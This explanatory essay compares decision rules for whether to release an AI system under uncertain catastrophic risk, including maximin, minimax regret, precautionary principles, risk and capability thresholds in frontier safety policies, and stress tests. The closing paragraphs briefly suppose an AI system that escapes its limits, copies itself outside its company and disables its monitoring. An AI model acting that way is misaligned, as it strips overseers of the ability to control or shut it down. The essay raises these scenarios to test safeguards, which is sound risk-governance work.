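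The capital charge raises the premium, sometimes to several times the insurer's expected loss. This could bring the premium close to the average harm by coincidence, but the charge compensates investors for the insurer's bad years and is unrelated to losses above the limit.

The $100 million limit also affects which safeguards an insurer will reward. The insurer can offer a discount for a safeguard that prevents incidents, because each one prevented saves it up to $100 million. A shutdown system that would reduce a $100 billion disaster to a $200 million one would save everyone else $99.8 billion, but the insurer would pay $100 million in both cases and so has no financial reason to lower the premium.

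## Decision rules that do not rest on expected loss alone

Unlike an insurer, a government deciding whether to allow an AI system usually cannot cap what it pays and leave the rest of the loss to others. Its advisers may also disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have proposed several decision rules for such cases.

Suppose the government can allow a full release, allow a limited release to vetted customers, or hold the system back. The table shows the net benefit of each option, in billions of dollars, in three possible states of the world.

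| Option | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Limited release | 70 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone agrees that the harmful state has a probability of 5%. If the catastrophic state has probability p, the benign one has probability 0.95 − p, and the expected values are

full release: 92.5 − 10,100p

limited release: 66 − 1,070p

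holding back: 0

If p is 0.1%, full release is best and is worth 82.4, compared with 64.9 for limited release. If p is 1%, limited release is best at 55.3, and full release is worth −8.5. Limited release becomes better than full release at about 0.29%, and holding back becomes best only above 6.2%.

### Judging options by their worst outcomes

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst state. Maximin favors holding back because the worst outcome of holding back is 0, while the worst outcome of releasing is a catastrophe. It would make the same choice if the catastrophe had a one-in-a-trillion chance, or if a benign release were worth a thousand times more.

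Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that the objection assumes people know the probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where they do not. He is more concerned that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on eliminating the first few and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

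Another old proposal is to treat all states as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the example supports him. With three equally likely states, holding back is best. If an analyst splits the benign state into 15 versions with the same payoffs, there are 17 equally likely states and limited release is best, although nothing about the system has changed.

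Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, counts missed gains as well as losses. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff in that state. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Full release has a maximum regret of 10,000 and limited release 1,000, both in the catastrophic state. Holding back has a maximum regret of 100, the gain it would miss in the benign state, so it is the best option under minimax regret, as it is under maximin.

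Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the worst outcomes are similar. Sunstein compares one option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with another that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is one unit better. If both options have their best outcomes in the same state, minimax regret picks the second, because choosing the first could mean missing a gain of 5.

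However, the choice under minimax regret can change when someone adds an option, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the government could also allow a worldwide release that would gain $5 trillion in the benign state, lose $50 billion in the harmful one and lose $20 trillion in the catastrophic one. Its maximum regret is $20 trillion, the highest of all the options. With this option available, holding back has a maximum regret of $5 trillion and limited release has one of $4.93 trillion, so the choice switches to limited release.

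### Using a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret do not use any information the advisers have about the probabilities. Suppose the advisers agree that p is between 0.1% and 1% but cannot narrow the range further. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker should calculate each option's expected utility under every credible set of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest result is highest. If utility is proportional to money in the example, the lowest expected values are −8.5 for full release, 55.3 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so the decision-maker would choose limited release.

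Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument builds on an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because if they thought red was less likely than black in that urn, they should prefer it when betting on black. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone who likes to hedge against unknown probabilities, and whose preferences meet several other conditions, will choose as if using their rule.

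The rule still depends on which probabilities count as credible. It would favor full release if the highest credible probability were below 0.29%, and holding back if that probability were above 6.2%. One adviser with an extreme estimate could therefore decide the result.

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from a proposed policy instead of agreed probabilities. Analysts test the policy under many combinations of assumptions, find those in which it performs badly, then revise it and test it again. The argument for it is that people who disagree about the future may still agree on a policy that does reasonably well in all the futures they consider plausible.

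Suppose the government will accept any option whose expected value is within $20 billion of the best. Limited release meets that standard for every p from 0.1% to 1%. Full release fails once p exceeds about 0.5%, and holding back fails throughout the range. The analysts would also vary the payoffs. If a leak from a vetted customer could raise the cost of a catastrophe above about $6.5 trillion, limited release would be worse than holding back at p = 1%. The government would therefore have reason to investigate how well the limits would hold. Officials still have to choose the tolerance, and at $15 billion limited release would fail at the low end of the range.

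### Putting a limit on the tail

A government could also maximize expected value among the options that keep the chance of a very large loss below some limit. The economist A. D. Roy argued in 1952 that investors think first about avoiding disaster and only then about returns. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people, asked how to distribute income, wanted to maximize the average while keeping everyone above a minimum.

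If the government allows at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than $1 trillion, full release is acceptable at p = 0.1% but not at 1%. Limited release is always acceptable because it never loses more than $1 trillion. If the government has to meet this limit over the whole range of p, it should choose limited release. Lowering the loss threshold to $500 billion would rule out limited release too, leaving only holding back.

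This kind of limit treats a $10 trillion loss and a $100 trillion loss alike. A limit on expected shortfall would distinguish between them, but it requires the average loss in the tail to be finite.

### What precautionary principles require

A precautionary rule gives severe possible outcomes more weight than expected loss does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the appeal of such rules to past cases in which governments ignored early warnings and allowed avoidable damage. Precautionary rules differ mainly in the conditions that trigger them.

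Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version of the precautionary principle borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner would use maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the threats must be realistic. In one of his examples, the first option brings either $100 or being shot, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

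These conditions are harder to meet than they look. If the government in the example has a credible estimate that the probability is between 0.1% and 1%, it has some reliable information, so the first condition is at best partly met. The $100 billion gain from full release is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. Society as a whole might care little about losing that gain, but a patient waiting for a drug the system could design would care a great deal. Sunstein objects that almost every real dispute over precaution involves large costs, and that a rule for cases where precaution costs almost nothing is trivial.

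Sunstein's own, more flexible principle, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected cost of a catastrophe, politicians put off measures whose benefits will come much later, and some risks have no known probability. The first two are reasons to correct mistakes in applying expected loss, and only the third departs from it. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein adds that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the two options offer similar gains, and following the rule does not cost too much. He also wants regulators to consider the best case, since a new technology might work "miracles".

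In a 2015 book, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three parts: how severe the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what to do in response. The response must also be proportional, which means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that the cheapest precaution to pass this test is best. Suppose a credible chance of losing more than $5 trillion is enough to require action. Limited release and holding back both prevent such a loss, but limited release costs less in the benign state, so Steel's version favors it. With a threshold of $500 billion, it would favor holding back.

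In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that covers fewer cases. If an action might cause systemic, irreversible ruin, its supporters have to show with near certainty that it is safe. The rule excludes local damage, including most nuclear accidents, but covers genetically modified crops, which Weitzman considered a minor worry. Sunstein quotes their warning that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks". The rule would probably not apply to the $10 trillion loss in the example, because that is about a month of world output and the world could recover from it. It would apply to a credible threat of extinction.

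These proposals also rest on different reasons for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from an unwillingness to take risks even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better foundation for precaution. Someone could, for instance, start from an option's worst outcome and weight each improvement on it by the square of its probability, so that a 95% chance counts as about 90%. In the example, that person would switch from full to limited release at p = 0.13% instead of 0.29%. This kind of caution still requires a probability, although it doesn't depend on deep uncertainty.

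*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule can capture precaution. It argues that various navigational practices match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

### When holding back is dangerous too

The main objection to precautionary principles is that there may be no safe option. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that because every course of action carries risks, a universal rule of precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all".

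Suppose the AI system could also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cost $10 trillion, and that the chance of such a pandemic, q, is also between 0.1% and 1%. If either kind of release would prevent it, both keep their benign payoffs in that state, while holding back loses 10,000. A rule against any option that might end in catastrophe now forbids all three. Maximin still gives an answer because it ranks options by their worst outcomes. It now selects limited release, whose worst outcome is −1,000.

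If only full release would prevent the pandemic, that option becomes the cautious choice, even though it looked reckless in the original table. All three options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose among them. Minimax regret favors full release, which has a maximum regret of 10,000, compared with 10,100 for the other two. The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule also favors full release, because its lowest expected value is −8.5, compared with −45.4 for limited release and −100 for holding back.

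| Rule | Original example | Either release prevents the pandemic | Only full release prevents it | What officials must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.1% | Full | Full | Full | Probabilities |
| Expected value, p = 1% | Limited | Limited | Limited if q is below 0.63%, otherwise full | Probabilities |
| Maximin | Hold back | Limited | Tie | A list of credible outcomes |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Limited | Full | A complete list of options |
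| Gilboa–Schmeidler | Limited | Limited | Full | A range of probabilities |
| Robust decision making | Limited | Limited | None passes | A range and a tolerance |
| Tail limit (0.5% chance of losing over $1 trillion) | Limited | Limited | None passes | A range and two limits |

Steel defends the precautionary principle by requiring consistency, which rules out any version that forbids the remedy it prescribes. Officials would then have to raise the standard of evidence or the severity threshold until some option passed. Gardiner, another defender, would disregard the pandemic if the threat were unrealistic, but Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic already involves judging its probability. When both threats are credible, officials have to compare how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects the principle partly because it doesn't determine what to do in practice, and prefers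 cost-benefit analysis supported by a written argument.

A government might also be able to create a new option, such as giving a pandemic agency full access to the system while keeping it from everyone else. In robust decision making, analysts look for one like this when none of the existing options passes.

### Limits on probability

Industries with a long safety record often avoid these arguments by fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance. The US aviation standard, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm this rate by observing flights, because by the rule of three that would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers can instead estimate it by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But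 if a shared software fault disables all three once in a million hours, the actual failure rate is about a thousand times the limit.

This approach is hard to apply to AI models. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that modern AI systems do not divide easily into parts with known failure rates. Where data are scarce, they recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A band from 0.1% to 1% fairly represents what the advisers in the example know, but which option has the highest expected value depends on where in that band the probability falls.

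Someone also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that many regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. A common limit on one person's risk of death is one in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable yearly probabilities range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, many industries use a cost-benefit test weighted toward safety, in which operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

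Full release and limited release in the example have the same chance of ending in catastrophe, so a limit on probability alone would permit both or neither. To distinguish them, the limit has to depend on the size of the loss. A regulator could allow a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion. Each has an expected loss of $10 billion, so the regulator would be treating the two risks as equally bad. If the regulator allowed only a 0.01% chance of the larger loss, it would be counting each dollar of that loss ten times as heavily.

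It also matters whether a limit applies to each kind of harm separately or to all of them combined. A developer that allowed a 0.1% risk for each of ten separate kinds of catastrophe could be accepting a total risk of almost 1%. The US space industry used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

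AI developers often measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. If the baseline includes rivals' latest models, ten releases could each add 0.1 percentage points of risk, staying under a limit of 0.2 points, but together raise the total risk by one point. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

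### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are the better guide in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine whether a company releases a model. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. They recommend setting a risk limit first, then working out which capabilities would probably push risk above it without further safeguards. Testers would then check models for those capabilities. A capability threshold set this way still depends on an estimate of risk, but the company makes that estimate before it has a finished model waiting for release.

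Developers have widely adopted capability thresholds, though not always in this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and includes capability thresholds among the elements those policies share. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was.

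The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models combines the two approaches. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code also endorses the precautionary principle but applies it modestly, by asking developers to consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

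The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own level but have to fix it in advance, so they cannot raise it when a release is due. This prevents one kind of self-serving decision, but the public, which would bear most of the harm, does not set the limit.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the EU code and California's AI law. It uses the California law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the second of three tiers if, for example, it substantially helps small organizations by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

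OpenAI has treated models as having reached a new threshold when it could not rule that out. This precautionary rule about evidence does not require estimating the probability of catastrophe. The later steps are less definite. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it weighs the scale and probability of harm in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It publishes no numerical limit for that risk. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

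Companies can also rewrite their rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed to pausing development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, and Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four main sections, which cover safety recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports (including their external review) and governance.

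A capability threshold can become outdated because the expected harm from a model also depends on who can use it and how well potential victims are defended. If ten times as many criminals gain access to a model, the expected number of attacks may rise about tenfold even though the model's test scores stay the same. If potential victims improve their defenses, the threshold may become too strict. Someone therefore has to keep estimating how much harm a given level of capability is likely to cause.

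### Stress tests without a probability

In a stress test, analysts assume that something bad has happened and check whether the system can cope. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers assume that a reactor loses its coolant at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system. The design passes only if the emergency cooling still protects the core. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the most critical moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight goes further and does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

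*R-BED*, a framework published in November 2026, applies stress testing to AI. It defines a stressed loss as the loss in a stated severe but plausible scenario, and requires no probability for that scenario. It calls for at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible harm and for any system with authority to act at scale. One example is the failure of a component that many safeguards share. If nobody has done the stress test, the claim that the organization could withstand the loss remains unresolved, even if the expected loss is small. *R-BED* does not permit full deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. *R-BED* also states that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

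Suppose the government in the original example could cope with a loss of up to $2 trillion. Full release then fails a stress test based on the catastrophic state, and limited release passes. The government does not need to know whether p is 0.1% or 1%, but it must believe that limited release would keep the loss to $1 trillion. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's cooling system will respond to a broken pipe, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI system would do after escaping its limits.

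Choosing a scenario also requires a judgment about probability, because calling one "severe but plausible" means judging it likely enough to matter. Almost any system would pass a test based on a one-day outage, and almost none would pass one based on the sudden loss of every computer in the world. Testers can also miss combinations of smaller problems. Touzet and colleagues note that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors of a kind that traditional pass-or-fail analysis had struggled to predict. In addition to fixed tests, the nuclear industry now uses probabilistic models to look for such sequences.

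No society can withstand extinction, so a stress test that included it would reject every system that could conceivably cause it. For such a threat, testers have to examine the safeguards instead, for example by checking whether operators could still shut down a system that had copied itself outside the company and disabled its monitoring. If they could not, the government would still have to decide whether that scenario was plausible enough to justify giving up the system's benefits.
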